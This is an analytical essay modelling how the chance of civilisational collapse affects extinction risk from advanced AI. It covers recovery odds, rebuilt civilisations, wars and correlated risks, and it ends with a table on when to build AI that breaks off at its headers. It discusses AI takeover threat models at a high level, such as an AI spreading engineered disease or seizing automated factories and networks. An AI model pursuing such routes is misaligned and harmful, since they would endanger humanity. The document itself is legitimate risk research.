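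The model below has five states: present civilisation, collapsed, recovered, extinct and safe. Let c be the chance of collapse before advanced AI, and r the chance of recovery after a collapse. (Earlier, r stood for the share of collapses that are permanent.) Let q be the risk of extinction by AI if present civilisation does not collapse first, and q′ the same risk for a recovered civilisation. "Safe" covers every future in which civilisation continues and AI doesn't cause extinction. A civilisation that never recovers counts as extinct, since some natural disaster will eventually destroy it.

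| From | To | Probability | Base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Extinct through AI | (1 − c)q | 18% |
| Present | Safe | (1 − c)(1 − q) | 72% |
| Present | Collapsed | c | 10% |
| Collapsed | Recovered | r | 90% |
| Collapsed | Extinct without AI | 1 − r | 10% |
| Recovered | Extinct through AI | q′ | 20% |
| Recovered | Safe | 1 − q′ | 80% |

AI can cause extinction either before any collapse or after a recovery, so

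all-time AI risk = (1 − c)q + c·r·q′ = 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 19.8%.

The deadline figure fell from 20% to 18%. The all-time figure falls by only 0.2 percentage points, so recovery cancels nine-tenths of the reduction.

The possibility of collapse doesn't change the all-time risk if r·q′ = q, or q′ = q/r. In the base case, this break-even value of q′ is 0.2/0.9, or about 22.2%. If AI would be more dangerous than that in a recovered civilisation, the possibility of collapse raises the all-time risk. The chance of collapse, c, affects the size of the change but not its direction, because c cancels out of the break-even formula.

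| Chance of recovery | All-time AI risk if q′ = 20% | Break-even value of q′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0% | None |
| 32%, the low end of Rodriguez's pessimistic range | 18.6% | 62.5% |
| 90%, Ord's assumption | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| 97% | 19.9% | 20.6% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The more confident people are of recovery, the less extra AI risk after recovery is needed for collapse to raise the all-time risk instead of lowering it. If the chance of recovery is 97%, the threshold for q′, the AI risk after recovery, is 21%. A recovered civilisation might be more careful because it remembers the collapse, or poorer and more warlike because of it, so q′ could be above or below the threshold. Either way, q′ has a limited effect on the all-time risk, because only 9% of futures in the base case include a recovered civilisation. Raising q′ from 20% to 30% brings the all-time risk to 20.7%.

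Further collapses hardly change these results unless collapse is common. If every recovered civilisation faces the same odds as the present one, the all-time risk A satisfies A = (1 − c)q + c·r·A, which gives

A = (1 − c)q/(1 − c·r) = 0.18/0.91 = 19.8%.

Even if each civilisation had a 50% chance of collapsing before it built advanced AI, the all-time risk (A) would be 18.2%, while the deadline figure would fall to 10%. Depletion matters more when collapse is this likely. If the chance of recovery were 90% after the first collapse, 60% after the second and zero after the third, the all-time risk would be about 16%. With the same recovery odds but the base case's 10% chance of collapse, it would be 19.7%.

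The all-time risk of extinction from either AI or collapse also includes the collapses from which nobody recovers. In the base case these add 1 percentage point, for a total of 20.8%, compared with 20% in a world that could not collapse. To keep the total at 20%, the AI risk after recovery would have to be 11.1%, a little over half its current level.

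## Would a rebuilt civilisation handle advanced AI more or less safely?

In the base case, a recovered civilisation has the same 20% risk of extinction by AI as the present one. No direct evidence supports this or any other figure, because no civilisation has built AI systems, collapsed and tried again. The arguments rest on analogies with past wars and plagues, or on guesses about what would survive. These arguments still matter because if the recovered civilisation's risk were a little over 22% instead of 20%, the possibility of collapse would raise the all-time risk.

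How safely a rebuilt civilisation would handle advanced AI depends largely on how long rebuilding takes. If a nuclear war wrecked most of the world's industry and people returned to today's technology within 20 years, many of those who ran the old laboratories and governments would still be alive. Even optimistic researchers expect rebuilding to take a little longer than that. If it took 300 years, nobody alive would have met anyone who remembered the old world.

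### Surviving machines and lost expertise

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without knowing how to train one. Safety depends much more on people and institutions, including researchers who can tell when a model is misbehaving, companies with testing routines, inspectors, and governments that keep their agreements. Much of the world's AI safety research happens in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, both plausible targets in a nuclear war. Survivors might therefore run powerful systems again before they had anyone who knew how to control them.

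This is a serious worry if rebuilding takes 20 years. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has ten million working AI chips when it collapses, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. About 1.2 million would still work 20 years later. Model weights stored on magnetic tape could easily last that long too, since manufacturers rate the tape for about 30 years.

At that failure rate, none of the chips would work after 300 years. The weights would survive only if people copied them onto new tape about ten times, including in generations when no machine could run them. Printed books can last 300 years, but AI researchers publish mostly online, so many of their papers might disappear too.

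Even in the 20-year case, the surviving models could not kill everyone unless somebody improved them, because the collapse came before advanced AI. That might take little work if the collapse came a year before advanced AI would have arrived, but if it came 30 years before, most of the research would remain to be done. Safety papers would survive in the same archives as papers on making AI more capable, and a safety researcher who was 30 at the time of the war would be only 50.

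Survivors might take longer than 20 years to make new chips. Ladish, in *One Hundred Opinions on Nuclear War*, thinks the world might temporarily lose whole technologies and supply chains after an all-out war. Advanced chips are a likely example, since a single Dutch company builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Survivors might spend years running old models on old chips, unable to train anything much larger.

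### Would scarcity make AI easier to control?

A shortage of chips and electricity could make the world safer by slowing AI development and limiting it to a few places. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes the danger of the opposite situation, a "hardware overhang", in which powerful computers are abundant and cheap. Many groups could then afford to build superintelligent AI, including some that couldn't afford a safety team. They would race one another and be harder for inspectors to find than a few large laboratories.

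In the 20-year case, scarcity probably helps safety. A government that controlled one of the few working power grids would know who was using enough electricity to run a large data centre. But it might not intervene, because a country short of doctors and engineers has a strong reason to use any AI it can get, and it might see the data centre as its best hope of recovery.

Chips and power could not still be very scarce by the end of a 300-year rebuild, or nobody would be able to build advanced AI. Whether knowledge or hardware returned first would matter more. If the old papers survived, engineers would know what to build long before they had the computers for it. The first group to build advanced AI would then probably be whichever large state or company first had enough hardware, leaving little time for an overhang to develop. If the papers were lost, people might make large numbers of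 computers for other purposes before rediscovering how to build advanced AI, which would produce the overhang. Something similar has arguably happened already, since chips made for video games turned out to be good for training AI.

### More years, but not much more research

In an early online exchange about nuclear war and later technologies, one participant reluctantly concluded that a nuclear war that didn't cause extinction would probably reduce existential risk, because people would have longer to think about the dangers while they rebuilt. Another expected the war's damage to clear thinking to outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

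In a rough calculation, the answer depends on how long survivors have to do safety research before they build advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a guess that each year of AI safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. If a collapse wiped out ten years' worth of that research, the base-case risk would rise from 20% to 30%. If survivors did research at a tenth of today's rate, they would make up two years' worth in 20 years, lowering the risk to 28%. In 300 years they would do 30 years' worth, more than replacing what was lost.

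But hardly anyone does useful safety research on machines that are centuries away. A participant in the same exchange argued that thinking in detail about a future technology is unproductive until there is a credible programme to build it, because there are too many possible designs to consider. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly argues that safety work becomes more relevant as advanced AI approaches, because researchers can be more confident about which techniques its builders will use.

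The useful time for studying AI safety is probably the last few decades before advanced AI, however long the rebuilding took. Engineers could get through those decades faster by learning from surviving papers which methods work. A civilisation that took 300 years to rebuild might then have less time to study nearly dangerous machines than we have had. It might also inherit good answers from the old safety papers, though people would have to believe those answers without having seen the failures that prompted them.

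### Defences against other weapons

An AI might try to kill everyone with an engineered disease, and a society that had lost its vaccine factories and hospitals would be easier to kill. If a nuclear war caused the collapse, it could make this worse. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, doubts that present nuclear arsenals could directly wipe out humanity. But he thinks states that fired all their nuclear weapons would be much more likely to use other weapons too, including pandemic bioweapons of the kind the Soviet Union developed for such a war.

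Twenty years later, survivors might still be living with those diseases and have little capacity to make vaccines. An AI could then cause extinction with less skill than it would need today. But it would have fewer automated factories, robots and computer networks to take over, and villages that grew their own food would not starve if it shut down the ports. I can't see a good reason to think that vulnerability to disease would matter more than these obstacles, or less.

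Over 300 years most of the difference should disappear. A civilisation able to build advanced AI would probably have modern medicine again.

### Who would lead, and with what values?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) compares a severe setback to a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. Today's world is more peaceful and democratic than most past societies, so a society that developed after a setback could easily be worse. The essay reports that Shulman, too, thinks the effects of such a setback on values and institutions could matter at least as much as the chance of extinction.

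The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead have both argued that a catastrophe would probably leave the world with worse values. MacAskill expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative and less trusting, while Beckstead worries that open societies would lose power to authoritarian ones. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, replies that they are too confident. A nuclear winter would probably be mildest in Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. (The list comes partly from asking language models, though it also cites a study that rates several island nations as the most resilient.)

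That is more reassuring about democracy than about AI. Australia and New Zealand have only about 33 million people between them and make no advanced chips. If rebuilding took 20 years, the leader in AI could well be whichever large industrial country had lost least.

One critic of very low estimates of nuclear extinction risk gave the example of a war between Russia and NATO that destroys the Western economies and their chip supplies, leaving China to dominate both the world and the development of AGI. The critic thought that most existential risk from nuclear war was indirect in this way, and that a dictator might use AGI to make totalitarian rule permanent. The person who made the low estimates would not have been surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to such a lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. The critic replied that the chance wasn't remote, but neither of them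 offered a calculation.

The same author also argued that the indirect existential risk from nuclear war must be tiny because the direct risk is. The author put the chance of direct extinction at about 6 in a trillion a year. 80,000 Hours had guessed that the indirect risk was about ten times the direct risk, which would make it about 6 in 100 billion a year. But this misuses the ratio, which 80,000 Hours chose assuming a much higher direct risk. Even if some people would survive almost any nuclear war, that is no reason to think they would govern AI well.

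Worse values in a rebuilt civilisation make a bad future more likely, but not necessarily extinction by AI. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts permanent totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe, but it would not add to the 20% in the base case, which covers only extinction. A dictator has an obvious reason to avoid building a machine that might take power from him, and could order every laboratory in the country to stop. But he might also punish engineers who warned him of problems.

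Competition between governments seems more relevant to extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that several countries began developing nuclear weapons because of wars: the United States during the Second World War, India after fighting China, and Pakistan after its defeat by India in 1971. Countries that had recently fought a nuclear war might rush to build AI for the same reason, and would have little trust in any treaty to slow its development. Survivors of a natural pandemic would have fewer enemies to race against.

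Over 300 years, today's alliances would mean little, so the question becomes which kinds of society tend to industrialise first. OscarD asked Claude, an AI system, to compile 74 major past civilisations, and found that democracy had arisen independently about four times. If each new society has a 4-in-74 chance of inventing democracy, the chance that at least one of 36 does so is

1 − (70/74)^36 = 86%.

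This calculation is crude, and OscarD calls the evidence weak. It also leaves open whether a democracy would be the first to build advanced AI. OscarD thinks one would be, because societies that share power widely tend to have better long-run growth. But the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that technology is more inevitable than democracy, because military rivalry forces states to improve their weapons whether or not they hold elections. Present-day China, for example, is technologically advanced but not a democracy.

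Remembering democracy would also help. OscarD expects people to remember it for tens or hundreds of years and want it back, so even a society that took 300 years to rebuild might not have to reinvent it. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, objected that values might not have time to recover before people built AGI, which could then make poor values permanent.

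*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) puts numbers on damage of this sort. One version of its model assumes that a full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the United States would reduce humanity's long-term potential by between 1% and 90%, with a median of about 9%. The width of that range indicates how little is known about the damage. Another version assumes a reduction of between 5% and 10%, with a median of about 7%. The researchers chose these figures as inputs, and they include the chance that civilisation never recovers, so they don't show how much riskier AI would become.

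### Would survivors be more cautious?

People who have lived through one catastrophe might take more care to avoid another. MacAskill and OscarD both expect this effect to be small, and think it could reverse if the survivors distrusted one another more.

Events after Hiroshima give some support to each possibility. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected the plan and tested its first weapon in 1949. Seeing what the bomb could do made control seem more urgent, but it also gave each side a stronger reason to want the weapon.

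Survivors might also learn to guard against the wrong danger. A participant in the early exchange suggested that fear of another nuclear war could overshadow other catastrophes. Another expected religious extremists to take over and treat any attempt to prevent the end of the world as blasphemy. Survivors would learn more about AI if it had helped to cause the collapse. In OscarD's example, a country falling behind in the race to superintelligence starts the war, so survivors could reasonably blame the race.

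Twenty years after the war, people who remembered it would still be running governments. After 300 years, caution would survive only if people had built it into laws and customs. Some precautions have lasted that long. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, introduced quarantine for travellers in 1377, three decades after the Black Death, and European ports were still using it in the nineteenth century. But repeated outbreaks of plague reminded people why they needed quarantine, and a civilisation that had lived without AI for 300 years would have no such reminders.

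### Which way do the two cases lean?

I expect AI to be somewhat more dangerous after a 20-year rebuild, at least if the collapse came from a war. Some chips and models would still work, many safety experts would be dead, and the surviving governments would distrust one another. Scarce electricity and fresh memories of the collapse would help, but perhaps not enough to offset these problems. A rebuild this short is also the case that matters most to forecasts ending in 2100.

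In the 300-year case, the arguments for higher and lower risk are close to balanced. The old hardware would be gone, and today's rivalries probably would be too. The present world is unusually cooperative and a new one would probably be less so, but that would raise the risk of extinction only if the present world were also unusually good at handling AI. A 20% chance that AI kills everyone suggests that it isn't. Without a better reason to change the estimate, I would leave it at 20%.

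Even a clear lean towards danger has a modest effect once the opposite possibility is included. Suppose that AI risk after recovery is either 30% or 10%, and that the higher figure is twice as likely. The average is

2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 10% = 23.3%,

which raises the all-time risk in the base case to 20.1%, compared with 20% if collapse were impossible. At odds of three to two the average is 22%, and the possibility of collapse still lowers the all-time risk very slightly.

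## What if collapse and AI catastrophe are not independent?

In the base case, AI is equally dangerous in every future that avoids collapse, and it plays no part in causing collapse. Neither assumption is very realistic. A war that stopped short of collapse could leave governments rushing to build AI with little testing. AI could itself bring about the collapse. The conditions that make a world prone to collapse, such as governments that can't cooperate, could also make AI more dangerous there. The true figure could be above or below 18%, depending on which of these connections matters most.

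### Wars that stop short of collapse

Most disasters are too small to end civilisation, but many of them could still affect how people build AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of collapse before advanced AI, as before, and a 20% chance of a serious crisis that civilisation survives, such as a long war between great powers. The other 70% of futures stay calm. If the risk from AI is 30% after a crisis and 20% in a calm future (more illustrative figures), then

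P(extinction by AI) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.20, or 20%.

Collapse takes two percentage points off the AI risk and the crisis puts two back, so the effects cancel exactly. In general they cancel when

chance of crisis × proportional increase in AI risk = chance of collapse,

which here is 20% × one half = 10%. The less likely collapse is, the smaller the increase has to be. At the 2022 tournament's rate, collapse has a 2.4% chance of happening by 2050, and a 20% chance of a crisis would cancel its effect if the crisis raised AI risk from 20% to just 22.4%. At the Metaculus rate, the crisis would have to raise it to 29.2%.

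A war could plausibly make an AI catastrophe more likely. Agreements on AI safety between rival countries need inspectors, shared test results and some trust, and few of these would last beyond the first weeks of fighting. Armies would want AI for planning, cyberattacks and drones immediately, so AI systems would get access to weapons and networks sooner than in peacetime. Engineers who wanted three more months of testing would have to persuade generals to fight without the weapon until then.

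But war could also slow AI down, most obviously if China invaded Taiwan and the supply of advanced chips stopped. If this delayed advanced AI by five years and safety researchers carried on as before, the risk would fall from 20% to 15%, based on the earlier guess that each year of research removes about one percentage point. Using 15% instead of 30% for the crisis futures lowers the total to 17%, which is below the base case.

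Safety researchers probably would not carry on as before. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, thinks a persistent slowdown in AI would help but is wary of temporary pauses, which could make the period afterwards more explosive, especially if some states worked on AI in secret during the pause. He thinks a pause could help if people used it to reach a shared understanding of the strategic situation. Countries at war over Taiwan would be unlikely to use it that way, and both sides would be building new chip factories as fast as they could.

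A Taiwan war would also make collapse more likely. The median expert in the 2024 nuclear survey thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear war. Suppose an early invasion doubles the total risk of collapse, from the Metaculus rate of 0.4% a year to 0.8%, and delays advanced AI from 2045 to 2050.

| | Chance that collapse comes first | Extinction by AI, if the risk without collapse stays at 20% |
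|---|---|---|
| No invasion, advanced AI in 2045 | 7.3% | 18.5% |
| Invasion, advanced AI in 2050 | 17.5% | 16.5% |

The invasion lowers the risk of extinction by AI by two percentage points only if it doesn't make people worse at handling AI. If the risk in futures without collapse rose from 20% to 22.5%, that would cancel the reduction. The evidence for an increase of that size is no better than the evidence for a decrease, so a Taiwan war could easily raise or lower AI risk.

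Whether to make any of these adjustments depends on what the 20% already includes. In the base case it was an average over peaceful futures and futures damaged by war, while in the crisis example it applies only to calm futures. With the crisis figures, the average over all futures without collapse would be 20/0.9 = 22.2%. A forecaster who has already included crises in the average should not add them again. Few forecasters say whether their published estimates include crises. Ord has said that his figures for risks such as nuclear war leave out their role as risk factors, for example the effect of coming close to a nuclear war that never happens.

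### Could the approach of AI start the war?

Cotton-Barratt mainly argues that AI will make nuclear war more likely. In an AI "takeoff", AI automates scientific and technological research, so technology, including military technology, advances much faster. Peace between nuclear powers depends on each being able to retaliate if the other attacks. If one country expected to lose that ability within a year or two, it might attack first.

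War is wasteful, so there should always be some deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Cotton-Barratt takes Fearon's reasons and some related ones and considers how a takeoff would affect each:

- **Promises that nobody can enforce.** A country about to build a weapon that would let it dominate the world could promise not to use it, but its rival would have no way to punish it for breaking the promise. The rival might therefore attack while it still could.
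- **Secrets.** A country with a hidden advantage can't demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its enemies a chance to respond. The faster technology changes, the more such secrets there are, and the easier it is for a government to fear a lead that its rival doesn't have.
- **Disputes with no middle ground.** One side might reject all powerful AI while the other insists on building it. Like Fearon, Cotton-Barratt thinks this is rarely a main cause of war.
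- **Mistakes.** Leaders would have to make decisions about weapons they barely understood, under stress and with no similar situations to learn from.
- **Leaders who don't pay for the war.** A dictator who expects AI to keep him in power without anyone else's support has less reason to avoid an unpopular war.
- **National pride.** People who feel threatened may refuse to give up any sovereignty, even to an international body that could prevent the war.

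Some of these could leave no peaceful arrangement that everyone wanted to keep. In other cases one would exist, but leaders would fail to find it or trust it in time. Cotton-Barratt thinks the second problem is easier to work on. AI could also help by checking compliance with arms treaties or suggesting compromises, but he expects the danger to rise before these tools are good enough to trust.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview, disputes part of this argument. Even if AI helped the United States destroy 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal in a surprise attack, the surviving 5% could still do terrible damage in return, and few leaders would risk that. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even after an attack disables their command networks. And when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't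 use them to conquer the world. But the two guests accepted that a very fast takeoff could leave countries vulnerable before they had time to adapt.

This is a good reply to the fear that the leading country would attack because it could get away with it, but it does less to rule out an attack by a country that is falling behind. Even if deterrence is as strong as ever, a government that wrongly believes deterrence is about to fail could still start a war.

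Cotton-Barratt suggests that, without looking at the details, one might think a tenfold increase in the annual risk of nuclear war about as likely as a tenfold decrease. The average of the two is (10 + 0.1)/2, or about five times today's rate, so the expected risk rises substantially even if both changes are equally likely. He doesn't estimate how much the danger would actually grow.

The timing of this extra danger matters because it arrives with AI. In the earlier calculations, pre-emption hardly affected the risk from AI in 2030 because collapse had little time to happen first. The table shows what changes if the hazard of collapse is 0.4% a year until three years before advanced AI, then rises to 4% a year.

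| Advanced AI arrives in | Chance of collapse first, constant hazard | Chance of collapse first, tenfold rise in last three years | Extinction by AI, with the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 17.7% |
| 2050 | 9.2% | 18.5% | 16.3% |
| 2065 | 14.4% | 23.2% | 15.4% |

If advanced AI arrives in 2030, the chance that collapse comes first is seven times as high as in the earlier estimate. It still averages 6.1% if the risk of collapse is as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold in the last three years before AI. So people who expect advanced AI very soon can ignore pre-emption only if they also think the race to build it won't lead to a great war.

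In the table, every such war stops AI development. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this would happen. In a footnote, he gives little credence to the idea that a nuclear war might be good because it would stop humanity before something worse happened. He thinks it more likely that most technological knowledge would survive and the surviving powers would be frightened, hostile and in a hurry to build AI. If half the collapses in the 2030 row were instead crises like this, with a 30% risk from AI afterwards, the chance of extinction by AI would be 19.4% rather than 17.7%.

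Some attacks might aim to stop AI without harming the rest of civilisation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will feel threatened by any rival close to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in every strategically important area. The three expect countries to respond with cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even physical strikes on its computers and power supply. Such an attack would delay advanced AI without a collapse if it worked and the rival backed down, but it could cause a collapse if the rival retaliated and the fighting escalated.

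### Collapse by many small failures

AI might also cause a collapse without a superpower war. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity in one decisive event, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken the economy, politics and public trust over years. Eventually society becomes so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed sets off a collapse.

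Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth. Nobody can reliably tell real recordings from fakes. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who trust them less as a result. Household devices give criminals a way into important networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets, already destabilised by AI trading, crash, and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because people no longer believe what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

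Each step in the 2040 scenario depends on the ones before it. A blackout in a trusting and prosperous country is mostly an engineering problem, but in the scenario it also disrupts banks, hospitals and the police, and each failure makes the others harder to repair. Kasirzadeh takes this approach from systems analysis, the field that produced World3.

One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but it doesn't show that it would be permanent. Supply chains recovered from Covid-19, and the studies of recovery discussed earlier suggest that people would probably rebuild even after losing most of their industry.

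Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter about this gap. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes, and argue that each step towards any of them needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could cause a blackout, for example, does not show that the survivors could never recover from it. By that standard, Kasirzadeh's scenario gives a believable route to a crisis, a less certain route to collapse and only a speculative route to permanent ruin. Kasirzadeh leaves probabilities for other work.

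The scenario is still a problem for the pre-emption argument, because its AI systems don't have to be capable of killing everyone. If they bring down industrial civilisation in 2040, nobody will build advanced AI in 2045. Under the definitions used so far, that collapse counts as pre-empting an AI catastrophe, even though AI caused it.

Suppose AI accounts for 4 percentage points of the base case's 10% chance of collapse, either through a war over who will control it or through accumulated damage. The size of "AI risk" then depends on which disasters the term includes.

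| What counts as AI risk | AI risk | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by advanced AI | 18% | 10% |
| Any extinction or collapse that AI causes | 22% | 6% |

The chance of one disaster or the other is 28% in both rows. But someone using the first row could conclude that AI is less dangerous because civilisation might collapse first, even though AI causes some of those collapses. In the second row, only collapses from other causes, which account for 6 percentage points, can pre-empt an AI catastrophe.

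Forecasters face the same problem. If a nuclear war began because one country was about to build superintelligence, it isn't obvious whether to count it as a nuclear catastrophe or an AI catastrophe. Some of the tournament's superforecasters may have included such wars in their 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. If so, the earlier estimate of collapse from other causes, which subtracts their AI figure from their total, still includes those wars. A forecaster could avoid the ambiguity by asking how likely a nuclear war would be if nobody were trying to build advanced AI.

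### When both risks are high in the same worlds

The two risks can be correlated even if neither disaster affects the other. A world whose governments distrust one another is more likely to have a nuclear war, and also more likely to have a reckless race to build AI. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises researchers for usually treating existential risks as nearly independent, and gives Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as an example. The criticism is fair to the book's list of separate probabilities, but Ord discusses correlated risks in Chapter 6 and Appendix D.

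The combined danger of two risks depends on how often both threaten the same future. In the base case, the risk from AI would be 20% if collapse were impossible.

| How the risks overlap | Extinction by AI | Either disaster | Reduction in "either" if collapse became impossible | Reduction in "either" if AI became safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never threaten the same future | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
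| They are independent | 18% | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| Every collapse strikes a world that AI would have destroyed | 10% | 20% | None | 10 points |

The total falls as the risks overlap more, because a future can be lost only once. The table illustrates Ord's conclusion that larger risks matter disproportionately more than smaller ones, and that this disproportion grows as risks become more correlated. Making AI safe does twice as much good as preventing collapse in the first row and 2.25 times as much in the second. In the third row, preventing collapse does no good. Ord also notes that these effects nearly disappear when all the risks are very small.

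The truth is probably between the extremes. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of possible world, and we can't tell which we are in.

| | Chance of collapse before advanced AI | AI risk if no collapse comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 18% | 35% |
| Safer world | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 10% | 20% |

The averages are the same as in the base case, and within each world the two risks are independent. But the chance of extinction by AI is

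0.5 × (0.82 × 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.168, or 16.8%,

which is lower than 18%. Nine collapses in ten happen in the dangerous world, where AI was more likely to kill everyone, so each collapse prevents more AI risk than it would in an average world. In general, with c for the chance of collapse and q for the AI risk in each world,

P(extinction by AI) = (1 − average c) × (average q) − covariance of c and q.

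The covariance measures how far c and q rise and fall together across the possible worlds. Here it is 1.2 percentage points. The total cut, from 20% to 16.8%, is a relative cut of 16%. This exceeds the upper bound derived earlier, the 10% chance of collapse, because that bound holds only for independent risks.

The two worlds could also represent a worried forecaster (first row) and a sceptical one (second row), since the forecasters who worry most about AI tend to worry more about other disasters too. Someone who gives both forecasters equal weight should arrive at 16.8%. Averaging each column before multiplying gives 18%, which is too high.

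The correlation could also be negative. If AI advances very fast, there is less time to make it safe, but also less time for civilisation to collapse first. If the chances of collapse in the table were swapped, so that the world with 35% AI risk had a 2% chance of collapse, the chance of extinction by AI would be 19.2%. Fast progress and distrustful governments therefore have opposite effects on the discount, and it is hard to say which matters more.

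### Why correlation strengthens pre-emption but a crisis weakens it

A link between war and AI risk raised the total in the crisis example because the crisis created new AI risk. It lowered the total in the example of the two worlds, where the correlation left the average AI risk at 20% and only changed which worlds the risk was in.

Both effects appear together if every collapse in the crisis example begins as a crisis. Then 30% of futures run into serious trouble. A third of those collapse, and the rest go on to face a 30% risk from AI. If nothing could turn a crisis into a collapse, all the troubled futures would face that 30%, and the total would be

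0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 23%.

The crises raise the AI risk from 20% to 23%, and collapse brings it back down to 20%. Collapse has only a 10% chance of happening, but it removes 13% of the risk (3 of the 23 percentage points) because it happens only in troubled futures, where AI is more dangerous. This reduction only offsets the risk that the same troubles added.

The right calculation depends on what the starting estimate covers. If the 20% already averages over tense and peaceful worlds, correlation makes the discount larger. If it describes a peaceful world, the forecaster should first add the danger from crises, then subtract the part that collapse pre-empts.

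### Could data reveal the connection?

Even perfect records of what happened to many civilisations would not show whether collapse and AI catastrophe are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved the equivalent result for animals that can die of several causes. Suppose each animal has one age at which it would die of heart disease if nothing else could kill it, and another for cancer. A researcher sees only the earlier age and the cause of that death. However closely the two diseases are linked, some model in which they are independent will fit the records exactly.

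The independent model is easy to construct. At each age, take

hazard of a cause = rate of deaths from that cause ÷ share of animals still alive,

and treat these hazards as independent. The model then reproduces every recorded death rate, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the diseases really are independent.

It can also give very wrong answers about what would happen if one cause disappeared. In an invented example, Tsiatis let the chance of avoiding the first cause until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ be

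e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂),

where the last term links the two causes. If the first were the only cause of death, 36.8% of the animals would live to age 10. A researcher who assumed independence would calculate e^(−2), or 13.5%, from exactly the same records.

If we had records of 1,000 civilisations like ours, we might find that collapse came first in 100, AI killed everyone in 168, and 732 escaped both. The dangerous and safer worlds described above would produce these numbers on average, and their AI risk would be 20% if collapse were impossible. Identical worlds with independent risks could produce the same averages, but their AI risk without collapse would be 168/900, or 18.7%. From these records alone, we could conclude only that the AI risk without collapse is between 16.8% and 26.8%, depending on how many of the 100 collapsed civilisations AI would otherwise have destroyed.

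*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) showed that, under certain conditions, the link between two risks can be identified using data on other characteristics of each case. For civilisations, those characteristics might include the number of nuclear powers or the number of companies racing to build AI. But we have only one civilisation to study, and neither collapse nor AI catastrophe has happened to it yet.

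The remaining options are to reason about causes, as Cotton-Barratt and Kasirzadeh do, and to ask forecasters more specific questions. For example, researchers could ask them to estimate the risk of extinction by AI with and without an invasion of Taiwan, and to give separate estimates for futures in which civilisation survives. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether forecasters expect a war to make AI more dangerous or mainly to delay it.

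## What does the risk of collapse imply for when to build AI and which risk to reduce?

The chance of collapse affects two decisions. One is how long to delay building AI in order to make it safer, since civilisation might collapse in the meantime. The other is how to divide money and effort between preventing a collapse and making AI safe.

### When to stop waiting

The simplest model of how long to wait comes from Binder (2021). Bostrom (2026) summarises its result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the model, people can build a superintelligent AI whenever they like. A safe one protects humanity from every other danger, and an unsafe one kills everyone. The longer people wait, the more likely the AI is to be safe, but something else might cause extinction first. The best date to build it is the one with the highest chance of a good outcome.

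Let x be the risk that AI kills everyone if people build it now, g the rate at which x falls, and b the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes. If people wait t years, the chance of a good outcome is

e^(−bt) × (1 − x), with x at its value in year t.

Each extra moment of waiting lowers the AI risk at a rate of g × x. It also costs b × (1 − x), because another disaster destroys a good outcome only in futures where the AI would have been safe. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

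g × x > b × (1 − x).

In other words, people should wait while the chance that AI is safe grows proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. The two sides are equal at

x = b/(g + b).

If AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should build AI once its risk is down to about 1%. When AI risk is 20%, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points and adds only 0.08 points of background risk. When AI risk is 1%, the reduction and the added risk are both about 0.1 points.

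The same formula works with a hazard of collapse in place of the 0.1%. The table assumes an AI risk of 20% today, falling by 10% a year. Building immediately would give an 80% chance of a good outcome in every row.

| Danger during the wait | Yearly hazard | AI risk at which to build | Length of wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
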